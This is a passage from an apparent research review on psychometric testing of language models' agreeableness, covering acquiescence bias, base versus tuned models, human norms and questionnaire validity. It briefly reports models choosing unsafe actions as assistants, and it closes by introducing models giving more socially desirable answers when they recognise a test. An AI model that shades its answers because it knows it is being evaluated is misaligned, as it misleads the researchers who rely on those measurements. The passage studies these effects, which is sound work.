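A score can be highly repeatable without reflecting a trait. A model that leans towards "agree" on every item will do so again when retested, and Meyer and colleagues found that such biases are stable within a model.

### How yes-saying creates a facet profile

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, can be mistaken for personality in a facet score. Lin cites a study by Sühr and colleagues in which models endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert".

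A model that rates every item 4 out of 5 scores 4 on each positively keyed item and 6 − 4 = 2 on each reverse-keyed item. If p is the share of positively keyed items, its average item score is 4p + 2(1 − p). A model that rates every item 2 averages 2p + 4(1 − p). The table applies both formulas to the agreeableness keys that Johnson published for the IPIP-NEO-120 and to the two-item facets of the 60-item form by Maples and colleagues.

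| Facet | Positive and reversed items (120-item form) | Rates everything 4 | Rates everything 2 | Rates everything 4 (60-item form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3 and 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Morality | 0 and 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Altruism | 2 and 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Cooperation | 0 and 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Modesty | 0 and 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Sympathy | 2 and 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
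| All agreeableness items | 7 and 17 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

On the 120-item form, the yes-saying model looks trusting but dishonest, quarrelsome and vain. On the 60-item form, it also looks warm and helpful. Its overall agreeableness score on the shorter form is exactly 3.0, so a researcher who checked only that score would see nothing wrong. The model gave the same answer to every item, so none of these results reflect the items' content.

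The no-saying model is more worrying for research on assistants. On the 120-item form, it scores as honest, peaceful and modest, with agreeableness above the midpoint, roughly as one would expect from a harmless assistant. This could easily happen in practice, since Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards "disagree" and others towards "agree".

A milder bias distorts the facets in the same way. Meyer and colleagues treat each rating as a trait level plus a bias b, which shifts every rating regardless of content. On a five-point scale, the facet score is then the trait level plus (2p − 1)b, where p is the share of positively keyed items. With b at 0.5, trust rises by 0.25 points per item and morality falls by 0.5, so if their true levels were equal, their scores would differ by three points on the 4–20 scale.

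Johnson knew that the keys were uneven. He chose items for internal consistency over balance, and saw little convincing evidence that yes-saying matters much in people. His choice was defensible for people. Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for about 16% of the differences in agreeableness between people, but about 81% of those between models.

Internal consistency is also a poor guide to item quality in models. Across 29 scales and tasks, the more evenly a scale mixed positive and reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers were (a correlation of −0.95). Cronbach's alpha ran from 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with almost all items keyed one way, which would normally indicate an excellent scale, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced scales. The morality, cooperation and modesty facets are each keyed entirely one way, so we can learn very little about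 a model from a high alpha on them.

### What balanced keys and corrections repair

With equal numbers of positive and reverse-keyed items, p is 0.5 and the bias term is zero. The Big Five Aspect Scales are nearly balanced. According to IPIP, the compassion scale has five items of each kind, and the politeness scale has four positive and six reversed. The model that rates everything 4 would score 3.0 on compassion and 2.8 on politeness, so most of the false profile disappears.

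Researchers who need the six facets can correct the scores instead. Let F be the average rating on positively keyed items and R the average rating on reverse-keyed items before reversal. Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait as 3 + (F − R)/2 and the bias as (F + R)/2 − 3. If a model's true level is 4 on every facet and its bias is 0.5, then on altruism F is 4.5 and R is 2.5, and the formulas give the correct trait of 4 and bias of 0.5.

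Morality, cooperation and modesty have no positively keyed items in the short form, so the researcher has to estimate their bias from other facets. In the example, the uncorrected morality score is 3.5, and adding the estimated bias of 0.5 restores it to 4. This works only if the model is equally biased on both sets of items. Johnson's index has the same limitation. It averages the ratings on 29 pairs of opposite items, but only three pairs come from agreeableness, and none from these three facets.

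A model that rates every item 4 gets a corrected score of 3 on every facet. This looks like moderate agreeableness, but the model didn't distinguish between opposite items, and the correction can't recover that missing information. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave all 300 items the same rating. Johnson's method, which he took from *The Developmental Psychometrics of Big Five Self-Reports* (Soto, John and colleagues, 2008), would give no result for such a model because it divides by the spread of the answers, which is zero. Researchers should publish the bias estimate beside the corrected score so that readers can spot these cases.

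Correcting for yes-saying has had mixed results in people. In Johnson's community sample, the short form's domain scores correlated 0.46 on average with acquaintances' ratings on one Big Five questionnaire, and the correction cut this to 0.08. This large drop suggests that the method removed much more than yes-saying. In *True or False Keying Direction and Acquiescence*, Primi and colleagues (2020) instead found that yes-saying weakened the predictive value of scales made only of positively keyed items, and they recommended balanced pairs. But *Item-pair measures of acquiescence* (2021) points out that people are more likely to agree with both items in a pair if both sound admirable, which looks like yes-saying.

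Commercial assistants may need less correction for acquiescence bias. The ten proprietary models in the study by Meyer and colleagues showed about as much of it on agreeableness as the median person, though the sample is small. For these models, social desirability bias may be the bigger problem, and balanced keys don't remove it. A model that rates every flattering statement 5 and every unflattering one 1 gets an acquiescence estimate of zero and the highest possible agreeableness score.

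## Comparing tuned models with base models and with people

Even a carefully measured agreeableness score is hard to interpret on its own. Researchers need the base model's score to find out how much of the tuned model's agreeableness came from tuning, and scores from people to find out whether that agreeableness is unusually high.

### Before and after tuning

Han and colleagues compared six open base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The set included two Llama models, two Qwen models, one Mistral and one OLMo, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each model took the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and a second questionnaire on self-regulation. The researchers used three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats, which gave 27 outputs per item.

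The tuned models scored about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness. Other traits changed more, with openness about 1.5 standard deviations higher and neuroticism about one standard deviation lower.

The study also reports a coefficient of 0.74 for agreeableness, from a regression that used the questionnaire scores to predict whether a model was tuned. With the other five scores held constant, one extra standard deviation of agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model was tuned by about 2.1 (e^0.74). The coefficient therefore doesn't measure the size of the gap. It was only just significant (p = .041), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 1.44, so the true relationship could be close to zero. Six pairs of small models also provide limited evidence about chat models in general.

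Scores on self-regulation and four of the Big Five traits varied significantly less in tuned models than in base models, but the difference for agreeableness, the fifth trait, was not significant (p = .54). This doesn't prove that the variability of agreeableness stayed the same, but it gives no reason to trust a single run more for a tuned model's agreeableness than for a base model's.

Part of the gap may have little to do with personality. A base model may not treat a questionnaire as something to answer. If it picked ratings at random, it would average 3 out of 5, and any tuned model that gave steady, flattering answers would score higher. The base models in this study didn't answer purely at random, though. Their more agreeable outputs also scored higher in self-regulation, as in people, and tuning strengthened this link (the coefficient rose from 6.60 to 11.36).

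The study can't show which kind of tuning raised the scores. Han and colleagues treat instruction tuning, RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO, a form of preference tuning without a reward model) as a single category, and they compare only the first and last stages. The results would look the same if supervised examples had produced the whole rise and preference tuning had either had no effect or lowered the scores.

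### Which stage raises the score

The TRAIT benchmark comes closer to an answer. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) took 71 items from the BFI and a short questionnaire on manipulative and callous traits, and used GPT-4 to expand them into 8,000 everyday situations in which someone asks what to do. Each question has four possible replies, two typical of a high scorer on the trait and two typical of a low scorer. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model's preferred reply is a high one, so random choices would score about 50. Two psychologists told the high replies from the low ones with 97.5% accuracy on 200 items.

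Lee and colleagues tested several base models along with chat versions from the same developers. The agreeableness scores below are averages over three prompt wordings.

| Model | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2 | 76.2 | +23.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 58.5 | 70.5 | +12.0 |
| OLMo 7B | 55.7 | 66.7 | +11.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.5 | 76.6 | +5.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.8 | 72.4 | −1.4 |

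The models that started nearest to 50 rose the most, and the chat versions ended up closer together than the base versions. Tuning seems to have brought these models to a similar level, rather than adding a fixed amount of agreeableness to each. A base score near 50 could again mean that the model's answers didn't depend on the content of the question. That is unlikely to fully explain Llama 2's score, because the same base model scored 75.6 on conscientiousness.

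Some of the changes depend heavily on the prompt. The base version of Gemma scored 49.2 with one wording and 74.3 with another. The chat version scored 73.6 with the second wording, so the 12-point rise disappears.

For two of the base models, Lee and colleagues also tested one version with only supervised tuning and another with supervised tuning followed by DPO.

| Starting model | Base | After supervised tuning | After DPO |
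|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (Tulu 2 versions) | 53.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr version after DPO) | 73.8 | 73.7 | 67.2 |

In the Llama 2 sequence, supervised tuning produced the whole rise and DPO made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues report that DPO raised the score by 0.6 points, which matches the result for the first prompt wording, but averaged over all three wordings, DPO lowered it by 0.6. In the Mistral sequence, supervised tuning did not change the score and DPO lowered it by 6.5 points. The score fell with every wording, by 3.2, 8.7 and 7.4 points. Neither sequence supports the idea that preference tuning makes a model more agreeable.

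The training data probably explain this, at least for the Llama 2 sequence. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to label text as high or low on each trait, then applied it to the supervised examples and to UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used for DPO. The supervised examples leaned towards high agreeableness, with a balance of 0.80. In UltraFeedback, the preferred answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones (a balance of −0.004), so DPO had almost no difference in agreeableness to amplify.

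Other preference data could therefore have a different effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a clear preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, for example, so a model tuned on it might well become more agreeable. Supervised tuning can also pass on the effects of preference tuning if a preference-tuned chat model wrote the example answers. So results from two sequences of 7-billion-parameter models are not enough to show that preference tuning doesn't matter.

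TRAIT also gives only a total score for agreeableness. To check that the questions covered the whole trait, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 label each one with a facet, such as altruism, compliance or modesty. They didn't publish scores by facet, so altruism and compliance could have changed in opposite directions after DPO in the Llama 2 sequence, even though the total stayed flat.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of emotion concepts, compared six checkpoints (saved versions) of the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, including one after supervised tuning and one after DPO. All six are public, so a researcher could run a cleaner test by giving each one a HEXACO inventory that includes Altruism and seeing at which stage Flexibility, Sincerity and Altruism change.

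### What the base model already contains

Pretraining can already push a model towards or away from good behaviour, so the base model may not be the neutral starting point that these comparisons assume. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch that differed only in the amount and content of their training text about AI. They asked each base model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action as an AI assistant. On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose training text included about 1% invented documents about well-behaved AI systems.

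The difference remained after all the models went through the same supervised tuning and DPO. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the two rates were 34% and 9%. Someone who saw only the tuned models might have attributed the better model's result to its tuning.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports similar evidence from persona vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that go with a trait. Researchers can add a persona vector to a model to strengthen the trait. For one trait, vectors taken from the Olmo 3 base model late in pretraining had a clear effect on the instruction-tuned version, while vectors from early checkpoints had no significant effect. The tuned model had apparently kept some of the base model's representation of the trait.

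A small gap in agreeableness between the base and tuned versions of a model could mean that tuning did little, or that the base model had already picked up the manner of a polite assistant from its training text. The second explanation might fit Mistral 7B, which scored 73.8 on TRAIT before any tuning. A researcher could check by giving the base model the inventory twice, once with an introduction that presents the respondent as an AI assistant and once without.

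### How models compare with people

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that modern models consistently score high on agreeableness. "High" can mean above the midpoint of the scale, which is how Shao and colleagues judged their nine models, or above the average person's score. These two benchmarks can differ a lot, because people's averages are often far from the midpoint.

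Bodroža and colleagues compared models directly with human norms, but their results are now mainly of historical interest. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and six other models in June 2024, each twice, five days apart. They also told the models to "Pretend you are a human", so the scores reflect role-play rather than the default assistant.

Subtracting the human mean from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation gives the model's distance from the average person. On BFI-2 agreeableness, Llama 3 averaged 4.33, and the human sample had a mean of 3.68 and a standard deviation of 0.64, so the model scored 1.02 standard deviations above the human mean. On HEXACO agreeableness, Llama 3 averaged 4.07, and the human sample had a mean of 2.78 and a standard deviation of 0.63, which puts the model 2.05 standard deviations above the mean. If human scores follow a normal curve,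 Llama 3's self-ratings were higher than those of about 85% of people on BFI-2 and 98% on HEXACO.

| Model | BFI-2 score | Standard deviations from human mean | HEXACO score | Standard deviations from human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.29 | +1.0 | 4.47* | +2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.67 | 0.0 | 3.35 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 3.58* | −0.2 | 4.07* | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.30 | +1.0 | 3.69 | +1.4 |
| Gemini | 4.17 | +0.8 | 4.22* | +2.3 |
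| Llama 3 | 4.33 | +1.0 | 4.07 | +2.0 |
| Mixtral | 4.25 | +0.9 | 4.00 | +1.9 |

An asterisk marks a score that was too unstable between the two sessions to meet the study's standard for interpretation.

Every model scored further above people on the HEXACO than on the BFI-2, mostly because people score lower on the HEXACO. Llama 3 also scored lower on it. People describe themselves as fairly kind and polite on the BFI-2, but the HEXACO agreeableness items cover grudges, temper and stubbornness, and the average person scores below the midpoint on those.

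The BFI-2 also has a lower ceiling relative to human scores. A model that gave the most agreeable answer to every item would score 2.1 standard deviations above the human mean on the BFI-2 and 3.5 above it on the HEXACO. The human norms come from two separate online samples, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the samples.

Bodroža and colleagues didn't report the four HEXACO facets separately, so these totals can't show whether the models were high on Flexibility.

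The study's cut-off can also be misleading because it separates nearly identical scores. Bodroža and colleagues counted a model as different from people only if its score was at least one standard deviation from the human mean. On the BFI-2, this made Llama 3 above average at 4.33 and GPT-4o average at 4.30. Each score's distance from the human mean is more informative than its label.

### Why steady altruism answers can have zero reliability

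HEXACO Altruism, which has four items, is the only facet in the study that addresses kindness separately. Four of the seven models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3) gave almost the same answers both times, so their reliability of zero on this facet does not mean they answered at random.

Llama 3's altruism score averaged 4.88, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between sessions. Only one pattern of scored answers fits these figures: 5 on all four items in one session, and 5 on three items and 4 on one in the other. The altruism score therefore differed by a quarter of a point between the two sessions.

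One of the study's two reliability measures, Cohen's kappa, asks how much better the agreement is than chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Llama 3's two sessions agreed on three items out of four, so observed agreement was 0.75. Chance agreement depends on how often each rating appears in each session. Since one session consisted entirely of 5s, and 75% of the ratings in the other were 5s, chance agreement was also 0.75. The top of the fraction is zero, and so is kappa. (The study used a version that gives partial credit for near misses, but the result here is the same.)

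The other measure, the intraclass correlation, is zero for a related reason. It depends on whether the items rated higher in one session are also rated higher in the other. If all the ratings in one session are equal, that session has no higher-rated items to compare with those in the other.

Very similar answers can therefore get completely different kappas. GPT-3 averaged 4.75 in both sessions and got a kappa of 1.00 because its single 4 fell on the same item each time. If the 4 had fallen on a different item in the second session, kappa would have been −0.33, with the same average. Mixtral scored 5 on every item in both sessions, the most consistent result possible, but its kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

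Bodroža and colleagues interpreted only scores with adequate reliability, so they counted altruism as above average for just GPT-3 and Mixtral. The four models with zero reliability also scored more than one standard deviation above the human mean of 3.97. When a model's answers are nearly all at one end of the scale, researchers should report how much the score changed between sessions alongside any reliability coefficient.

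The comparison with people is limited here too, because the highest possible altruism score is only 1.4 standard deviations above the human mean. Llama 3 scored 1.2 standard deviations above it, so its lead over people could not have been much larger. That lead was smaller than on HEXACO agreeableness, but this doesn't make Llama 3 less altruistic than agreeable.

### The facet scores that exist

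The fullest set of facet scores comes from *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which asks models for advice rather than for descriptions of themselves. *ValueBench* turned the items of 44 inventories, including the HEXACO, into questions. For example, "I dislike unpredictable situations" became "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?" Six chat models answered in up to 50 words, and GPT-4 Turbo rated how far each answer leaned towards yes, from 0 to 10. Ren and colleagues reversed the ratings for reverse-keyed items, then averaged the ratings for each facet.

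The table gives averages for all six models, for the four that had RLHF (two GPT and two Llama 2 models), and for the two Mistral models, which did not have RLHF, according to Ren and colleagues.

| HEXACO facet | All six models | Lowest and highest | Four with RLHF | Two Mistral models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 9.5 | 8.5–10 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Patience | 7.1 | 6.5–8.25 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Flexibility | 6.7 | 5.5–7.75 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
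| Forgivingness | 6.5 | 5.25–7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Modesty | 5.5 | 4.25–7 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Gentleness | 4.9 | 4–6 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Sincerity | 4.1 | 2.75–6.25 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Every model scored close to the maximum on Altruism, while Flexibility scores were only moderately high. These models seem to have recommended kindness much more firmly than giving way. No model scored above 2 out of 10 on ValueBench's separate submissiveness scale.

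However, a score near 5 doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a moderate level of the trait. Whether someone should help people in need has an obvious answer, but whether they should go along with a suggestion depends on the suggestion. A model that replies "it depends" to every Flexibility question will score about 5, even if it would give very one-sided answers in a real case. Ren and colleagues give no human scores on the same scale, so we can't tell whether 6.7 for Flexibility is high or low.

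The low Sincerity score may partly reflect how statements were converted into yes-or-no questions, rather than a tendency to flatter. A statement about what someone would never do makes an awkward yes-or-no question, and both the model and the rater could easily mix up what "yes" and "no" mean. Anyone who wants to use this score should read the converted questions first.

The difference between the two groups of models is weak evidence about preference tuning. The models with RLHF scored higher on Altruism and lower on Flexibility, as one would hope from a harmless assistant that can maintain its position. But the groups also differ in developer and training data, and one of them contains only two models. The gap in Flexibility is 0.7 points, while models within the RLHF group differed by up to 2 points. The HEXACO scores move in steps of 0.25, which suggests four questions per facet, so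 changing one answer from a clear no to a clear yes would shift a score by 2.5 points. The models without RLHF may also have had other preference tuning, such as DPO.

The ratings contain some error. GPT-4 Turbo rated every answer, including its own. As a check, a sociology student judged which answer in each of 100 pairs leaned more towards yes, and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 80% of them. The sample left out pairs that GPT-4 Turbo had rated equally.

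ValueBench also confirms that a scale's name is a poor guide to its content. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.8 on one inventory's Cooperation scale and 2.3 on another's Cooperativeness scale. A summary that reported only one of these scores could make the model look either very cooperative or hardly cooperative at all.

Above all, advice to a user differs from both self-description and behaviour. A high Altruism score shows that the model encourages generosity in others, but the model may not rate itself as generous on the original questionnaire.

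None of these comparisons gives facet scores for a model released in 2025 or 2026. ValueBench tested models that are now several generations old, and the studies of newer models, including the one by Shao and colleagues, report agreeableness as a single number. Rescoring the IPIP-NEO answers that Meyer and colleagues collected from 56 tuned models may be the quickest way to fill part of the gap. Once corrected for yes-saying, those answers could show whether the models rate themselves equally high on altruism, modesty and trust. They couldn't settle the question of compliance, which would need new HEXACO data.

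## Checking whether the inventory is valid for a model

A personality inventory gives a score to anything that can pick a number from 1 to 5. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

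A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists validated the IPIP-NEO, the BFI-2 and the HEXACO on people, so interpreting a chat model's score for Altruism or Flexibility requires separate evidence.

### What measurement invariance requires

Psychologists face a similar problem when they take a questionnaire from one culture to another. The scores are comparable only if respondents with the same trait level answer alike in both groups. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and define it as:

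F(X | trait = y, group) = F(X | trait = y)

Here X stands for the answers to the items, y for any level of the trait, and F for the probability distribution of the answers. Once a researcher knows how trusting a respondent is, learning that the respondent is a model rather than a person shouldn't change the answers the researcher expects. Models can still be more trusting than people on average.

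To test this, researchers usually describe each item with a simple equation:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is at 0, which here is the average person's level. The loading is how much that expected answer changes when the trait rises by one standard deviation.

Suppose two items, "Trust others" and "Trust what people say", measure trust, and in people both have an intercept of 3.4 and a loading of 0.7. In models, the first item has the same values, but the second has an intercept of 4.2 and a loading of 0.1, perhaps because almost every chat model has learned to take users' messages at face value. These invented numbers give the following expected answers.

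| | Person, trust at 0 | Person, trust at +1 | Model, trust at 0 | Model, trust at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trust others" | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| "Trust what people say" | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Average | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

A model with the same trust level as the average person scores 0.4 points higher than that person, so the high intercept distorts the comparison with people. The low loading also makes the scale understate differences between models, since one standard deviation of trust adds 0.7 points to a person's score but only 0.4 to a model's. The low loading is the more serious problem because it means "Trust what people say" hardly measures a model's trust.

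If only the loadings are equal across groups (metric invariance), researchers can compare how the trait relates to other variables in each group. To compare average scores, they also need equal intercepts (scalar invariance). The finding that Llama 3 scored two standard deviations above people on HEXACO agreeableness relies on scalar invariance, which Bodroža and colleagues didn't test.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues give a real example from the BFI-2, the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring a standardised loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which was 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4.

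This example is weaker than it looks because all 100 runs used the same model and the same prompt. GPT-4 answered 18 of the 60 items identically every time, and most of the remaining variation came from random sampling of words. A person who took the test 100 times in a week would probably not reproduce the Big Five either, because their answers would vary with mood and attention rather than personality.

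### Looking for the human structure in models' answers

Another way to create variation is to have a model play many characters. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, after testing the models without characters.

In the test without characters, the models answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that over a million people had taken online. The models tended to agree with both items and their opposites. The researchers measured this by reversing the scores on the reverse-keyed items and subtracting their average from the average of the other items. The difference should be close to zero, as it was in people. A respondent who strongly agreed with everything would get 4. GPT-4 got 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people, and the other two models got up to 1.5.

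The researchers then gave the BFI-2 to each model 100 times, each time with a different short biography that mentioned things like a love of hiking. A statistical analysis of people's BFI-2 answers produces five clear groups of items, one for each domain, with reverse-keyed items pointing the opposite way. None of the three models produced this pattern, although GPT-4 partly separated the reverse-keyed items from the rest.

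Sühr and colleagues also tested facets, which few studies of models have done. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed set of traits reproduces the correlations between items. The comparative fit index in the table has a maximum of 1, and 0.95 or more counts as acceptable. Each value is an average over the five domains, for models that saw all the items in one conversation.

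| Respondents | Fit with one trait per domain | Fit with three facets per domain |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Adding facets improved the fit for people and made it much worse for GPT-4. Taken at face value, this would be a serious problem for facet scores, because GPT-4's answers would reflect something like a general trait but not its individual facets.

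However, the comparison was probably unfair to the models. One trait per domain is the special case in which facets correlate perfectly, so adding facets that are free to correlate can't make the fit much worse. The size of the drop in fit, and the relationship between the published fit indices, imply that the analysis of the models' answers required the three facets to be uncorrelated, which is unrealistic for parts of the same trait, such as compassion and respectfulness. The human figures come from the original BFI-2 study, which seems to have let facets correlate. So we still don't know whether the three-facet structure of agreeableness fits models' answers.

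The lack of five clear groups is better evidence that the BFI-2 worked differently in these models. Cronbach's alpha did not reveal this difference, averaging 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people.

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) reached a similar conclusion with the HEXACO. They gave 365 people in the UK its 60-item form and a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits, such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty. Three GPT models each answered both questionnaires about 400 times, at randomly chosen temperatures.

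The human participants' HEXACO answers largely formed the expected groups. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most groups looked arbitrary, and one consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible. On the dark-trait questionnaire, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers didn't correlate in a way that suggested any underlying trait.

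Ordinary scoring would have hidden most of this. All three models scored higher than people on HEXACO agreeableness. Honesty-Humility correlated negatively with the four dark traits both in people (−0.33 to −0.57) and in GPT-4 (−0.22 to −0.24), so a researcher who looked only at total scores might have decided that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4. They clearly didn't work for GPT-3.5, which scored higher on psychopathy and cruelty in the runs where it scored higher on honesty (correlations of about 0.41).

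The variation in this study again came from repeated runs of one model, and Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that no test can be validated on a single individual. Their results are good evidence against treating 400 runs as 400 respondents, but much weaker evidence about whether HEXACO scores can distinguish one model from another.

### The case for validity

The best evidence for using personality tests on models comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), who tested 18 models with the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI. To create variation, they combined 50 short biographies with five item instructions and five answer formats, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They presented each item separately and recorded the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability.

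They then checked whether the two inventories agreed. A model's IPIP-NEO agreeableness score should correlate strongly with its BFI agreeableness score (convergent validity) and much less with its BFI extraversion score (discriminant validity). They required correlations between matching domains to average at least 0.60 and to exceed correlations between different domains by at least 0.40.

| Model | Correlation between matching domains | Lead over different domains |
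|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Larger instruction-tuned models did well, and every base model failed. Agreeable people report less aggression, so the study also compared agreeableness with questionnaire scores for physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility. The expected negative correlations appeared in the larger PaLM models and in most tuned models from other families. Cronbach's alpha for agreeableness was 0.97 in both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B.

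A general tendency to agree, or to give admirable answers, is unlikely to be the whole explanation for these results. It should make scores for different traits rise together, but in the best models matching traits correlated much more strongly than different ones. Still, the separation was far from complete. Matching traits correlated at 0.90, which was 0.48 higher than the average for different traits, so different traits still correlated at about 0.4, ignoring the sign.

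The study also had fewer than 1,250 independent respondents, because each biography appeared 25 times. It used the same combinations of instructions and answer formats for both inventories. If one format pushed a model towards higher ratings, it could have raised the scores on both inventories and made them appear to agree.

Serapio-García and colleagues didn't rely on factor analysis for a related reason. They said their repeated biographies didn't provide enough random variation between individuals. They did run an exploratory factor analysis, in which more than 72% of items fell under the expected domain for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, but fewer than 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral. The stronger models' answers therefore had a recognisable Big Five structure, which conflicts with the 2023 results for GPT-4. The difference could be due to the models, the longer inventory or the way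 the researchers created variation.

The study also had four models write social media posts in character, and software rated the personality in the posts. These ratings correlated 0.67 on average across models with the characters' questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the prompts described each character with phrases such as "extremely" agreeable, and those phrases shaped both the posts and the questionnaire answers, so the correlation mainly shows that the models could follow a description consistently.

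The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits its conclusion to some models "under specific prompting configurations". Those configurations didn't include a default assistant, and the validity checks covered domains such as agreeableness rather than their facets.

A HEXACO study also had partial success with characters. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, had GPT-4 write biographies for 310 characters whose jobs roughly matched the census for England and Wales. Each character then rated itself on 1,710 adjectives, as 310 real people had done in a 2004 study by Ashton, Lee and Goldberg that supported the six-factor model.

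When the researchers extracted six factors, three were coherent and resembled Honesty-Humility, extraversion and agreeableness, mostly described by their negative ends. The other three had negative alphas, so their adjectives didn't belong together. Honesty and agreeableness were separate factors for GPT-4, which is encouraging for the question of compliance and kindness. But the factors overlapped little with the human ones. Agreeableness matched best, scoring 0.15 on a measure where 1 means identical. GPT-4 also wrote the biographies, so the factors may reflect its stereotypes about which traits go together in people.

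### What counts as a respondent

Much of the disagreement between these studies is about what counts as a respondent. Researchers can treat a model as one individual or as a population of individuals to sample, and the same questionnaire can look valid under one approach and meaningless under the other.

| Respondent | What varies | What a good result would support |
|---|---|---|
| One run of a model | Random choice of words, sometimes temperature | Structure in the model's random variation |
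| One character played by a model | The biography or trait description | Measuring how the model portrays different people |
| One model as the default assistant | Training, size and developer | Comparing assistants with one another |

Suppose an assistant gives the most agreeable answer to every item when it answers as itself, but plays 50 characters convincingly. The inventory would rank the characters correctly, and Serapio-García and colleagues would find good validity. But we would still learn little from the assistant's own score about whether it really differs from other assistants, because they might all give the same flattering answers.

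Conversely, a model's random variation could have no structure, as Peereboom and colleagues found, while its average score still reliably separated it from other models. So neither kind of study settles whether facet scores can be used to compare default assistants, which requires a study with models as the respondents.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, took this approach with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They treated each of 17 models as one individual and averaged five runs. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the items. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one.

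Related scores correlated as psychological theory predicts. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores did not match what the models did in realistic tasks, as Han and colleagues also found for personality. Agreement between questionnaires is therefore not enough to show that they measure anything useful. This study also did not firmly establish that agreement. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and none of the three it tested did.

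Small samples are the main practical problem with treating models as respondents. Psychologists normally run factor analysis on hundreds of people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many are variants of a few base models and may answer almost identically. Jung and colleagues avoided factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha because nobody has established what a proper sample of models would be.

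### Scores that rise when a model recognises the test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch. They found that changing the number of items per batch could make social desirability bias stronger.

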